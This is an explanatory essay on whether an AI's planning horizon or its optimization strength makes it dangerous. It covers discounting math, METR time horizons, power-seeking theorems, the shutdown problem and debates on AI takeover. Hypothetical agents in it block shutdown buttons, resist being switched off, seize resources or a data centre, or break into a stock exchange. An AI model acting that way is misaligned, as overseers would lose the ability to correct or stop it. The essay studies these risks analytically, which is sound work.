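# Planning horizon and optimization strength as sources of AI danger

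## What are planning horizon and optimization strength?

Planning horizon and optimization strength are two properties of agents. An agent is anything that chooses actions for their results, such as a person, a company, a chess program, or an AI system that writes and runs code. The planning horizon is how far ahead an agent looks when comparing the consequences of its actions. Optimization strength is how reliably it finds actions that score exceptionally well by its own standard, whatever period that standard covers. People who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about which property is the source of the danger. Some think the danger comes from goals that reach years or decades ahead, because an agent with such goals has both the time and a reason to gather power. Others think a strong enough optimizer is dangerous even if it cares only about its current task.

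Suppose an AI system is far better than any human at achieving its goals, and all of those goals concern the next hour. If such a system is safe, developers could keep building stronger systems and focus on keeping them short-sighted. If it isn't, short-sightedness provides much less safety than it seems to.

### Discounting and the cut-off

Most of the exact vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The agent maximizes a "return", a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula, which written out is

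G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. Each further step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, ten steps of delay shrink a reward of 100 to about 35. At γ = 0.99, it takes about a hundred steps to shrink the reward that much.

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which researchers use as a rough measure of how many steps ahead matter to the agent. *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with learned models of the world, calls this sum the effective planning horizon. The horizon is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Its length in clock time depends on how often the agent acts. An agent that acts once a second needs a γ of about 0.9997 for an effective horizon of one hour.

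The effective horizon leaves out a substantial share of the total weight. The share that lies more than H steps ahead is γ^H, so at γ = 0.9 about 35% of the weight falls beyond the agent's ten-step horizon. Jan Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, in which the horizon covers all but a share ε small enough to ignore. Its length is log ε divided by log γ, rounded up. If one ignores the last 5%, the horizon is 29 steps for γ = 0.9 and 299 for γ = 0.99. A large enough reward beyond even this horizon can still affect what the agent does now. At γ = 0.9, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about one part in 38,000 of its value, so a reward of 40,000 at that distance still outweighs a reward of 1 now.

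Lengthening an agent's horizon by raising γ can change its choice and then change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork whose right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and then −50, for a return of 50γ − 50γ². Suppose the left-hand branch gives an immediate reward of 8. A very short-sighted agent goes left because it heavily discounts the later rewards on the right. A very far-sighted agent also goes left, because it gives the loss of 50 almost as much weight as the gain. Only agents with γ between 0.2 and 0.8 go right.

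Another experiment shows that a small increase in γ can change behavior abruptly. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared an agent that values information with one that plans for reward alone, in small problems where gathering observations helps the agent choose well. At γ = 0.9 the two behaved identically, because the payoff from several observations in a row was too far off to matter. At γ = 0.99 the information-valuing agent's success rate was higher by 22 percentage points in one problem and 7 in another. These are toy problems, but small differences in γ matter beyond them, since raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 extends the planning horizon from 20 steps to 100.

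Leike's framework also allows a hard cut-off, where the weights drop to zero and the agent "does not care what happens after time step *m*". Unlike with discounting, no reward after *m* is large enough to matter. An agent that gives no weight to outcomes after a short, fixed period is a *myopic agent*, and the AI system in the opening question is one. In reinforcement learning, a natural place for the cut-off is the end of an *episode*, the stretch of activity over which training scores an agent. Nothing that happens after the episode affects that score. An episode can be a game of chess or one attempt at fixing a bug.

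The scoring defines an episode, but an agent's goals may extend beyond it. Training might produce an *on-episode reward-seeker*, an AI that aims only for high reward in the current episode. (This is one kind of *fitness-seeker*, an AI that aims to do well in training, evaluation or selection.) Training might instead produce an AI with a *beyond-episode goal*, a goal about outcomes after the current episode ends, as long as that goal doesn't lower its score too much.

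"The next hour" is also ambiguous. It could mean a fixed hour that ends at three o'clock, or a window that always covers the sixty minutes ahead. Marcus Hutter compared such schemes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*. A sliding window with a sharp edge makes an agent inconsistent. At noon the agent gives no weight to a reward due at ten past one, and may use up the resources needed to get it. At a quarter past twelve the reward falls inside the window, and the agent would rather have kept them. Such an agent also always has another hour to care about. The safety question is simplest for a fixed deadline, because the agent gives no weight to anything after it.

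### Four things people call a horizon

The word "horizon" covers at least four quantities, and arguments about AI risk slide between them easily.

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it plans, and its *goal horizon* is the latest time at which outcomes still matter to it for their own sake. The two are easy to confuse because γ sets both in the formula above, but they can differ. *POMRL* studies agents whose designers judge them by one discount factor and let them plan with a smaller one. When an agent has learned its model of the world from little data, its long-range predictions are mostly error, so it does better, even by the larger discount factor, if it plans less far ahead. With more data, the best planning horizon grows. So an agent can care about a distant future that it barely plans for. Planning past the goal horizon has little point, because outcomes that late don't matter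 to the agent.

A third quantity is how long a task takes, and a fourth is how long the effects of an action last. Someone who throws a lit cigarette out of a car window in August looks perhaps two seconds ahead and finishes the task in one, but may leave a hillside burnt for thirty years. Likewise, an AI system might delete a company's only copy of its records to free disk space for a ten-minute job. An agent with a short goal horizon gives no weight to effects beyond that horizon, good or bad, but its actions can still have them.

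The best-known "horizon" in AI measures the third quantity in human time. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, publishes a *task time horizon* for each major model. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines it formally, using p(t) for the probability that a model succeeds at a task that takes a human time t. This probability falls as t rises, and the 50% time horizon is the t at which it passes one half. The paper gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, so GPT-4 succeeds about half the time on a task that takes a person four minutes, such as looking up a fact.

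METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the figure as a measure of difficulty. The figure doesn't measure the model's own running time, and METR notes that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also doesn't measure how much the model cares about the future. A myopic agent that was good enough at programming could score sixteen hours, compared with two minutes for a clumsy agent with plans for the next century.

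Long tasks in METR's measure surely take some ability to connect steps, because METR excludes jobs that split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, while a typical long task is more like debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault. But METR (2026), a note by one of the measure's main authors, reports that time horizons on visual computer use are 40 to 100 times lower than on software tasks, partly because the models see poorly. Poor vision does not shorten a model's goals, so this finding should settle that the figure measures competence rather than planning. Its steep rise, about sixfold in the nine months before the note, is therefore closer to a rise in optimization strength than to a rise in either the planning horizon or the goal horizon.

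### Counting strength in bits

Strength needs a measure that makes no mention of time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed one in 2008 in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires two ingredients, a ranking of possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences and some way of counting or weighing those outcomes. Take the outcome that the agent achieved. Find the share of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high. Then

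strength in bits = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

Optimization strength can be measured in bits, where each extra bit means hitting a target half as large. If only one of a lock's 10,000 codes works, opening it means hitting a target of one in 10,000, or 13.3 bits. If 100 of the codes work, opening it counts as 6.6 bits.

Yudkowsky extends the idea from outcomes to plans. Given a utility function and the likely consequences of each plan, we can measure how improbably good the chosen plan is among all available plans. This version is more useful here because it concerns choice and excludes some of the luck. One person in 10,000 opens the lock by guessing, and that person also scores 13.3 bits under the formula. The score an agent achieves *reliably*, over many attempts, is the strength that matters for safety.

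Readers pointed out several weaknesses in the measure under the original post. One objected that wealth and power also let people reach unlikely outcomes, so the bits mix skill with resources. Another complained that the figure ignores how many attempts the search took and seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem. Both complaints are fair, but the first matters little when the subject is danger, since an agent that reaches an improbable result through wealth is as worrying as one that does so through skill. The second is more serious, because describing the same choice with more irrelevant options can inflate the count. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several proposals, starts from a default distribution over outcomes, such as what one would expect if the agent did nothing, and changing that default changes the number of bits. Yudkowsky grants that nobody can calculate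 the figure for most real problems, so it is useful as a definition to reason with, but in practice tests of capability have to substitute for it.

Suppose one agent makes ten choices in a row with four options each, and another makes five choices with sixteen options each. Both have 4¹⁰ = 16⁵ = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible plans, so if each picks its single best plan, each exerts 20 bits of optimization. The first agent looks twice as many steps ahead, but the bit count doesn't reflect this difference. It doesn't reflect discounting either, because discounting affects which plan ranks highest, not the number of plans.

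### Why the two are hard to pull apart

That a measure ignores the horizon does not make strength independent of it. With *b* options per step, an agent that plans *T* steps ahead chooses among b^T plans, and the most selection it can exert is

T × log₂(b) bits.

With four options at each step, the ceiling on optimization is two bits per step. Doubling the number of steps doubles the ceiling. To match that without looking further ahead, an agent would have to square its number of options at each step, going from four to 16, or from 16 to 256. Lengthening the horizon is therefore the easier way to raise the ceiling. If several plans tie for best, the agent exerts fewer bits than the ceiling allows.

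A longer horizon gives an agent more possible plans, but a weak agent mostly cannot tell them apart, and learning which ones are good can take a lot of experience. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) considers agents that look at action sequences of length W and bounds the experience they need to learn a task by T²A^W, where A is the number of actions and T is the length of the task. With four actions, each extra step of lookahead multiplies that bound by four, so going from five steps to ten multiplies it by 1,024. Real problems are often easier than this. In 82% of the paper's benchmark problems, a shorter lookahead measure could replace W in the bound.

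A one-hour horizon can still allow a lot of optimization, because *T* counts steps and a computer can take many more steps in an hour than a person can. At one action per second with four options each, the ceiling is 7,200 bits, compared with 20 in the example above. No agent could search all the possible action sequences, but the ceiling would not be what limits it.

The table gives an example of each combination, with "horizon" covering both how far the agent plans and how far its goals reach.

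| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Weak optimizer | A thermostat that switches the heating on or off by the present temperature | A saver who wants to be rich in thirty years and picks shares at random |
| Strong optimizer | Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, playing to win the current game | A space agency that designs a probe to pass Neptune twelve years after launch |

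Deep Blue is the obvious example of a harmless system that optimizes strongly over a short horizon. As Yudkowsky notes, it has to optimize each game separately. But the only actions open to it were chess moves. A system with a similar horizon and strength that can run code, send messages and move money has very different plans to select from, and Deep Blue's record is no evidence about what the best of those plans would look like.

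### Two theses

The dispute is over two claims. In both, "catastrophe" means either *loss of control* (humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems) or irreversible harm on a very large scale.

The first claim is that long-term goals are *necessary* for catastrophe. The usual argument for it relies on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, especially power. Power takes time to gather and its benefits come later, so an agent that doesn't care about the future would seem to have no use for it. One plausible way for agents with short-term goals to bring about catastrophe would be enough to refute the first claim.

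The second claim is that optimization strength within a short period is sufficient for catastrophe. Deep Blue refutes the literal claim, so the version worth testing requires that the agent be strong across a wide range of actions in the real world. Defenders of this version have to show that such an agent's best plan for the next hour is likely to be ruinous, and that the agent could find that plan in the time available.

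If agents of that kind can exist, the two claims cannot both be true, though both can be false. Short-sighted systems might cause a catastrophe in some circumstances, such as when thousands of them run at once, even if strength alone is not enough to cause one.

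## Does looking further ahead make an agent seek power?

If power is useful mainly for what it lets an agent do later, an agent's interest in it should grow with its discount factor. Several researchers have tried to prove results of this kind, but they have proved more limited ones. Looking further ahead changes which options count as powerful and makes an agent willing to give up more to get them. An agent that looks only a little way ahead may still take power if it has to give up little to do so.

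### Power as an average over goals

The best-known attempt comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a map of states on which each action takes the agent to a next state, sometimes by chance. A reward function R attaches a number to every state. The power of a state s is how well a perfect agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

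POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can collect starting from s under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of s, because the agent is already there and can't change it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step, so a far-sighted agent doesn't score higher just because it adds up more steps.

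In the graph below, an agent at the start can go to the hub or to the fork. A loop (↺) marks a state the agent can never leave.

```
                      ┌──> a1 ──┐
          ┌──> Hub ───┼──> a2 ──┼──> d ↺
          │           └──> a3 ──┘
Start ────┤
          │           ┌──> b1 ↺
          └──> Fork ──┤
                      └──> b2 ↺
```

Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. From the hub, the agent picks the best of three rewards, which is 3/4 on average, and enjoys it for one step. Then it sits at d forever, with an average reward of 1/2. The first step carries a share 1−γ of the total weight and all later steps together carry γ, so

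POWER(hub) = (1−γ) × 3/4 + γ × 1/2 = 3/4 − γ/4.

From the fork, the agent picks the better of two rewards, which is 2/3 on average, and keeps it. The fork's POWER is therefore 2/3 at every γ.

| γ | POWER of the hub | POWER of the fork |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 1 (limit) | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The power-seeking action is to go to the hub when γ is below 1/3 and to the fork when γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0, with rewards of this kind, the state with the most immediate successors has the most POWER. Near γ = 1, POWER depends mainly on where the agent can end up, and the three-way choice at the hub hardly matters because it affects only one step.

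The reversal comes early because the hub's advantage is brief. If each of its three branches gave the same reward for ten steps before reaching d, the ranking would reverse at a γ of about 0.90, an effective horizon of roughly ten steps. So whether an agent counts as "far-sighted" here depends on how its horizon compares with the time its options last.

### From having power to seeking it

POWER describes a state by averaging over many possible goals, but an agent with one particular reward function has no reason to care about goals it doesn't have. Turner and colleagues therefore also examine how many reward functions make a given action the best one.

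At γ = 0, power does not affect the agent's choice. The agent picks whichever of the hub and the fork has the larger reward, so it picks each for half of reward functions, even though the hub has more POWER. At γ = 0.1, the hub is the better choice for about 50.6% of reward functions. At γ = 0.9, the fork is better for roughly 65%, and this share approaches two thirds as γ nears 1.

The effect is much larger when one action rules out nearly all later outcomes. Turner and colleagues use a position in Pac-Man where moving left means death and the other directions lead to thousands of long-run outcomes. If three moves are open and rewards are again independent, dying is the best move for a third of reward functions at γ = 0. Near γ = 1, dying is best only if the "game over" state has a higher reward than every other state where the agent could stay. With a thousand such states, this is true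 for fewer than one reward function in a thousand. Shutdown has the same structure, since an agent that has been switched off stays in one state. This is the clearest formal support for the idea that long horizons make agents resist control.

But the tendency doesn't require a long horizon. To define "most" reward functions, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. Suppose the futures open after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures open after another, and the agent can reach these futures only through those actions. Then at least as many of the shuffled functions favour the first action as the second, at every γ. So even a very short-sighted agent can tend to keep its options open, though the share of reward functions that favour doing so may be as small as 50.6%.

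These proofs assume an agent that always finds the best policy, so they hold optimization strength at its maximum and vary only the horizon. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxes this assumption and finds similar tendencies in any agent whose decisions depend on the expected utility of outcomes. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking rises with the amount of power the agent stands to gain.

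None of this involves anyone else losing power. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when or why this happens.

### Crowding in a maze

In 2022, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo used grid simulations to study the question of conflict. They first calculated the POWER of every cell in a maze for a single agent that plans perfectly, using random rewards. At γ = 0.01, all the junctions had about the same POWER, because only neighbouring cells mattered. At γ = 0.99, a few cells near the centre of the maze had much more POWER than the rest, and two junctions with the same number of exits could differ a great deal. The agent might need at least ten steps to get from one junction to a good cell at the far end of the maze, but could reach any cell from the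 other within seven.

They then put two agents on the same grid. The agents' preferences over positions tended to conflict even when their final goals didn't. Harris next barred the agents from standing on the same cell. This reduced the conflict over positions between short-sighted agents but increased it between far-sighted ones, probably because far-sighted agents want the same few central cells, while short-sighted agents mostly want free space around them.

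A grid is much simpler than an economy, and these agents could compete only for cells. But the result shows a way for a longer horizon to create conflict between agents with compatible goals, which a theorem about a single agent cannot show.

### Patience and the off switch

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) considers one kind of power, an agent's control over its own shutdown. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that such an agent is hard to design.

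The first theorem concerns an agent that can influence the button. Say that if the agent does nothing, there is a 50% chance that someone presses it. The agent can block the button and lower this to 10%, or push it and raise the chance to 90%. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the theorem's six conditions, which in plain words are:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
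- Its preferences are transitive, so if it ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes better.
- It doesn't mind a shift of probability between two prospects that it ranks equally.
- It chooses by first predicting its own later choices and then working backwards.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

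Suppose the agent would rather keep working than shut down, and blocking the button raises its chance of continuing from 50% to 90%. By the third condition, it prefers the higher chance, and by the last, it doesn't care about tampering in itself, so it blocks the button. By the same reasoning, an agent that would rather shut down pushes the button. By the second theorem, agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference one way or the other.

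None of the arguments so far depend on a long horizon. An agent that cares only about the next hour, and expects someone to shut it down in ten minutes, would lose fifty minutes of reward. It will block the shutdown button if it loses nothing by doing so.

Patience matters in the third theorem, where an agent must give something up to influence the button. Thornley shows that agents patient enough to be useful will make early sacrifices to prevent or cause a later press, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step, discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per step, and is certain to be shut down after ten steps unless it blocks the shutdown. Blocking saves every reward from the eleventh onwards, which is worth γ¹⁰/(1−γ) to the agent now. At γ = 0.5 this is 0.002, so the agent would give up almost nothing to block the shutdown. At γ = 0.9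 it is 3.5, and at γ = 0.99 it is about 90. If blocking only lowers the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10%, each figure falls to two fifths of its size.

Lowering γ isn't a complete solution, because an agent needs patience to be useful. An agent that won't spend an hour building a tool that saves ten hours of later work would be a poor engineer. A hard cut-off helps when people press the button only after the agent's deadline, because a myopic agent then loses nothing and has no reason to stop them. The agent still has something to lose if they press it before the deadline.

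Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out the case where someone *asks* the agent to shut down. His dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running, yet prefer to stop once people have asked it to. Thorstad's first reason is that an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it defied a request, which breaks the sixth condition. The second is that a request to stop is evidence that continuing could end in disaster, so an agent that wants to avoid disaster has reason to comply.

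The second reason weakens as the horizon shortens. If the disaster would come tomorrow and the agent cares only about the next hour, the warning gives it no reason to stop. Only the first reason works at every horizon, so anyone who relies on short-sightedness to keep an agent safe also needs the agent to respect requests. Thornley doubts that developers can easily train an aversion to button-tampering. Thorstad replies that training can be imperfect without coming close to producing an agent that ignores emphatic warnings of catastrophe. The theorem doesn't settle this disagreement, because it takes the agent's preferences as given.

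### When near-absolute power is in reach

All the results about γ depend on modelling goals as a stream of discounted rewards. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops this assumption and uses a model with no discount factor. His agents move through a decision tree of choices and chance events until they reach one of a fixed set of final outcomes, which their goals can rank in any order. He concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth but is often of little use for prediction.

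Moderate amounts of power often can't be compared. Suppose one option lets an agent bring about outcome A or B, and another lets it bring about C or D. Neither option gives more power for every possible goal, so an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals can't predict which it will choose. Tarsney argues that prediction gets easier when agents have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. In his set-up, an option that lets the agent secure whichever outcome it wants for certain is at least as good as every other option, whatever its goals. If the agent can secure any outcome it chooses with 99% probability, and utilities run from 0 to 1, the option is worth at least 99% of the best result, so the agent would prefer an alternative only if that already offered nearly the best result.

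This points towards optimization strength as a source of danger. Whether an agent can get near-absolute power depends on its abilities and its position in the world, and a higher γ doesn't provide either. A clerk who cares about the year 2500 can't get that kind of power. The horizon still matters in one respect, because the agent has to gain power before the outcomes it cares about are settled. But a stronger agent may need less time to do so. How much less depends on speeds and obstacles, which the theorems don't model.

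An agent that wants people never to lose control can't achieve this by taking control from them, even if doing so would give it absolute power. The argument that looking further ahead makes an agent seek power therefore predicts little about an agent whose goals include how things come about.

### Useful for a goal, or pursued by an agent?

A second 2026 paper, Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that even if power would help with a goal, it doesn't follow that an agent with that goal will pursue power. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

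Raising the discount factor γ makes power worth more for almost any single goal, but it doesn't determine what else the agent values. Lowering γ also affects those other values. If an agent cares about human welfare only until five o'clock, that value gives it no reason to avoid harm at six. A short horizon can therefore remove some of the agent's restraint along with some of its motive to seek power, though a rule against stealing would hold at any horizon.

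Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the counting argument, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland, at any γ. Either developers can easily remove the danger by adding a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat its states as much the same as shutdown, in which case we can infer little about what agents will do from the number of states.

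The graph from earlier has the same weakness. Suppose we split d into three states, each with its own random reward and each reachable from any of a1, a2 and a3. The agent at the hub now picks the best of three rewards for the first step and the best of three for all later steps, so the hub's POWER is 3/4 at every γ, and the fork's POWER never overtakes it. Whether a longer horizon changes which action seeks power can therefore depend on how finely the modeller divides the world into states.

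A related theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) explicitly assumes a long horizon. As Thorstad presents it, an agent in an unfamiliar situation can either shut down or go to states that it could keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and one of the recurring states produces a function that doesn't, provided γ is high enough. With ten recurring states, each function that favours shutdown has ten counterparts that don't. We can infer likely behaviour from this count only if training is equally likely to produce each of these functions. Thorstad finds this implausible, since a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one before.

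Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some shuffled reward functions may be more likely than others. But Turner and Tadepalli speculate, in a passage quoted in Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), that different reward settings in training would give agents different internal goals, and that most settings would then produce agents that seek power. That could be true, but it is a claim about how training works that the theorems don't establish, so Thorstad has the stronger argument here. His objection to counting doesn't apply to Thornley's result, however, because that result starts from one agent's preferences and involves no counting.

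The same is true of an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad examines in the 2024 paper. It has no discounting and a fixed number of steps. The agent values usable resources in several regions, weighting each differently, and can burn a unit in one region to create a unit in another. Suppose the region where humans live has a weight of 1 and another region has a weight of 2. If the agent burns a unit in the human region to create one in the other, it loses 1 and gains 2 at each step. The trade is worth 1,000 with a thousand steps left and 1 with one step left, so the agent makes it either way. Thorstad points out that designers could give the human region the higher weight. The agent would then move resources into that region, and a longer horizon would only make it more willing to do so.

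## Is a long-term goal necessary for loss of control?

The theorems about power don't establish how far into the future an agent's goals must extend for it to benefit from taking control from humans. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that an agent has a reason to remake the world only if it gives enough weight to very distant outcomes compared with near ones. For example, someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend their time gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing. AI systems might have only short-term goals, which Grace lists as one of the gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity.

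Grace thinks AI systems could get long-term goals either because people train them to have such goals or because the goals arise unintentionally. She expects limited demand for training such goals, because people plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, and she is unsure how often they would arise unintentionally. If both are rare, she imagines a world much like today's "but with cleverer short-termism", full of agents that work on near-term problems and have no reason to scheme on a large scale.

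### How long is long-term?

Some people do have goals that reach a century ahead, such as limiting sea level rise, and would want AI systems to help with them. But a better reply from Grace's critics is that a goal only a few years away could be enough to motivate a takeover. If an AI could take over the world within a year, doing so might well be the best way to achieve a goal due in three. They thought a year was probably an overestimate of the time needed.

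The goal horizon an agent needs to benefit from taking over depends on how long the takeover lasts and how much it raises the agent's reward. Suppose an agent earns a steady reward of one unit a year, earns nothing during the year it spends taking over, and afterwards earns twice as much as before. With a goal horizon of two years it breaks even, and with three years it earns 4 units instead of 3. If control multiplies its reward by ten, it breaks even at a little over 13 months. If control adds only 1%, it breaks even at 101 years. These break-even horizons shrink to a twelfth if the takeover lasts a month instead of a year.

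Grace's conclusion holds for agents that would gain little from control, and there may be many of those. A system that writes next month's advertisements can do nearly all of its job without controlling any newspapers. Her conclusion fails for agents whose goals are so hard that control would help a lot. It also gets weaker as agents get stronger, because the faster they can take control, the shorter-term the goals for which doing so is worthwhile. The chess player in her example is harmless because a game is too short to earn a fortune and spend it on training.

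A hard cut-off might still limit the damage after a takeover, because a myopic agent has no use for power once its deadline has passed. If it seized a data centre to finish a calculation by Friday, it would gain nothing by keeping the engineers out on Saturday. But it would also have no reason to spend Friday afternoon making sure that they could get back in. This limit wouldn't apply to an agent with a sliding window, because its horizon keeps moving forward and it always has a further use for power.

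### A ban on long-term planners

In the 2024 *Science* article *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed writing the distinction between short-term and long-term agents into law. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. When people give such an agent the goal of maximizing its reward and at some point withhold the reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove them from the process if it gets the chance. Cohen and colleagues don't expect tests to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. They would therefore forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

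The proposal depends on strength as well as horizon, since it would allow weak long-term planners. It would also allow a very strong agent with a short horizon. As with the shutdown button, such an agent has a reason to interfere if people would otherwise withhold its reward before its deadline, but it has little time to do so. The line that Cohen and colleagues draw is therefore reasonable only if an hour, or a day, is too short for the agent to stop those people.

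### Two firms

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) gives the most detailed argument that loss of control requires long-term goals. Barak and Edelman accept that within a few decades AI will outdo today's humans at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. They also accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build a powerful AI with long-term goals, but they doubt that it would defeat humans helped by powerful AI with short-term goals.

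Barak and Edelman say an agent has a goal if, looking back, pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of what the agent did. The goal is long-term if it takes planning comparable to a world takeover in time span, complexity and the number of other agents involved. Winning a chess game and picking shares today for the best return next week are short-term goals, while maximizing a company's market value over the next decade is a long-term one. They count designing a bridge as short-term even though the bridge must stand for many years, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Whether a goal is short-term therefore depends a lot on whether someone can judge the work when it is handed over. A short-term AI in their sense can still act in the world, for example by driving cars and trading shares.

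One reader objected that science doesn't fit this classification. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture when it wasn't at all obvious that the outline would be useful, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. A larger problem is that the classification defines takeover as a long-term goal. Barak and Edelman write that short-term machines can't, by design, have the goal of taking over the world. That may be true of such a machine's final goals, but it doesn't settle what the machine would do to achieve them. The share-picker, for example, could raise next week's return by breaking into the stock exchange.

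Their argument is only about AI systems taking control from humans. They don't claim that short-term AI is safe. They write that people will use it for war, surveillance and manipulation, and they mention more lethal weapons among the risks. They say a loss of control would require more than the existence of a powerful long-term AI. In several key domains, *only* AIs with long-term goals would have to be powerful, so that any country or company that kept to short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage. If this condition fails, the long-term AI faces a humanity much better equipped than today's.

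Grace makes a similar point with an example from art. An AI agent that made pictures would be much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with image-generating software.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser has to explain how each decision would improve some measure that people understand. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, for example. An AI chief executive could do better than a human with such advisers only by using strategies that can't be explained this way. Chess engines find moves of this kind, such as giving up a queen because there is a good answer to every reply the opponent could make, many moves deep. A company that followed such a strategy would have to trust it blindly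 and carry it through to the end before seeing any benefit. Barak and Edelman find little or no evidence that strategies like this work outside games, and they doubt that a sensible board would agree to one.

They add that checking is easier than discovering. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates now learn it. An AI with a complicated plan could likewise explain the plan to a simpler checker. This helps the first firm only if its human managers can tell a sound explanation from a merely persuasive one. Critics compare the managers to a layperson settling a dispute between two senior software engineers who both care only about looking good today.

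### How far foresight reaches

Barak and Edelman back the human chief executive mainly because they think intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. Their reason is chaos, the tendency of small errors in some systems to grow exponentially. If forecast errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely adds about ten days of useful forecasts, and another thousandfold improvement adds only ten more. Past some point, the best model does no better than a simple rule, such as predicting average weather for the season. Heavy computation improves weather forecasts for days to weeks ahead. Barak and Edelman expect something similar in business and politics, where outcomes depend on many people who are hard to predict.

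This is a good argument against the picture of superintelligence in which an AI foresees the moves of governments and rivals years in advance, but not against planning in general. As *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out, the same reasoning would show that humans can't plan much either, yet humans have built states and power grids. They did so by finding regularities in the world. Chaos protects humans from being outplanned only if they have already found nearly all of the regularities worth finding, and chaos theory doesn't imply that they have. Weather forecasts have improved a great deal with better technology, even though their accuracy still falls steeply as they extend further ahead.

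An agent can also manage with short forecasts if it keeps correcting its course. A driver can cross a city without being able to predict the traffic forty minutes ahead. Chaos mainly damages plans whose early moves help only if a long series of later events goes exactly as expected.

A more technical objection is that the standard results on chaos concern systems that stay within bounds. In such a system, information about the starting point gradually disappears until only a fixed distribution of possible states remains. Resources and technology aren't bounded in this way on any scale that matters here, and economic output has long kept growing without leveling off. An agent that gets ahead early may therefore stay ahead, even if nobody can predict the details.

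Defenders of the essay answer that the future consists of a trend, which a simple rule predicts about as well as anything can, and noise that nobody can predict. That seems right about forecasting, but "more money and more computers will be useful" is a simple rule that holds despite the noise, and both firms know it. The contest between them then depends on who is better at getting the money and computers. This is largely a matter of writing software, making deals and finding security holes, all short-term tasks at which Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to excel.

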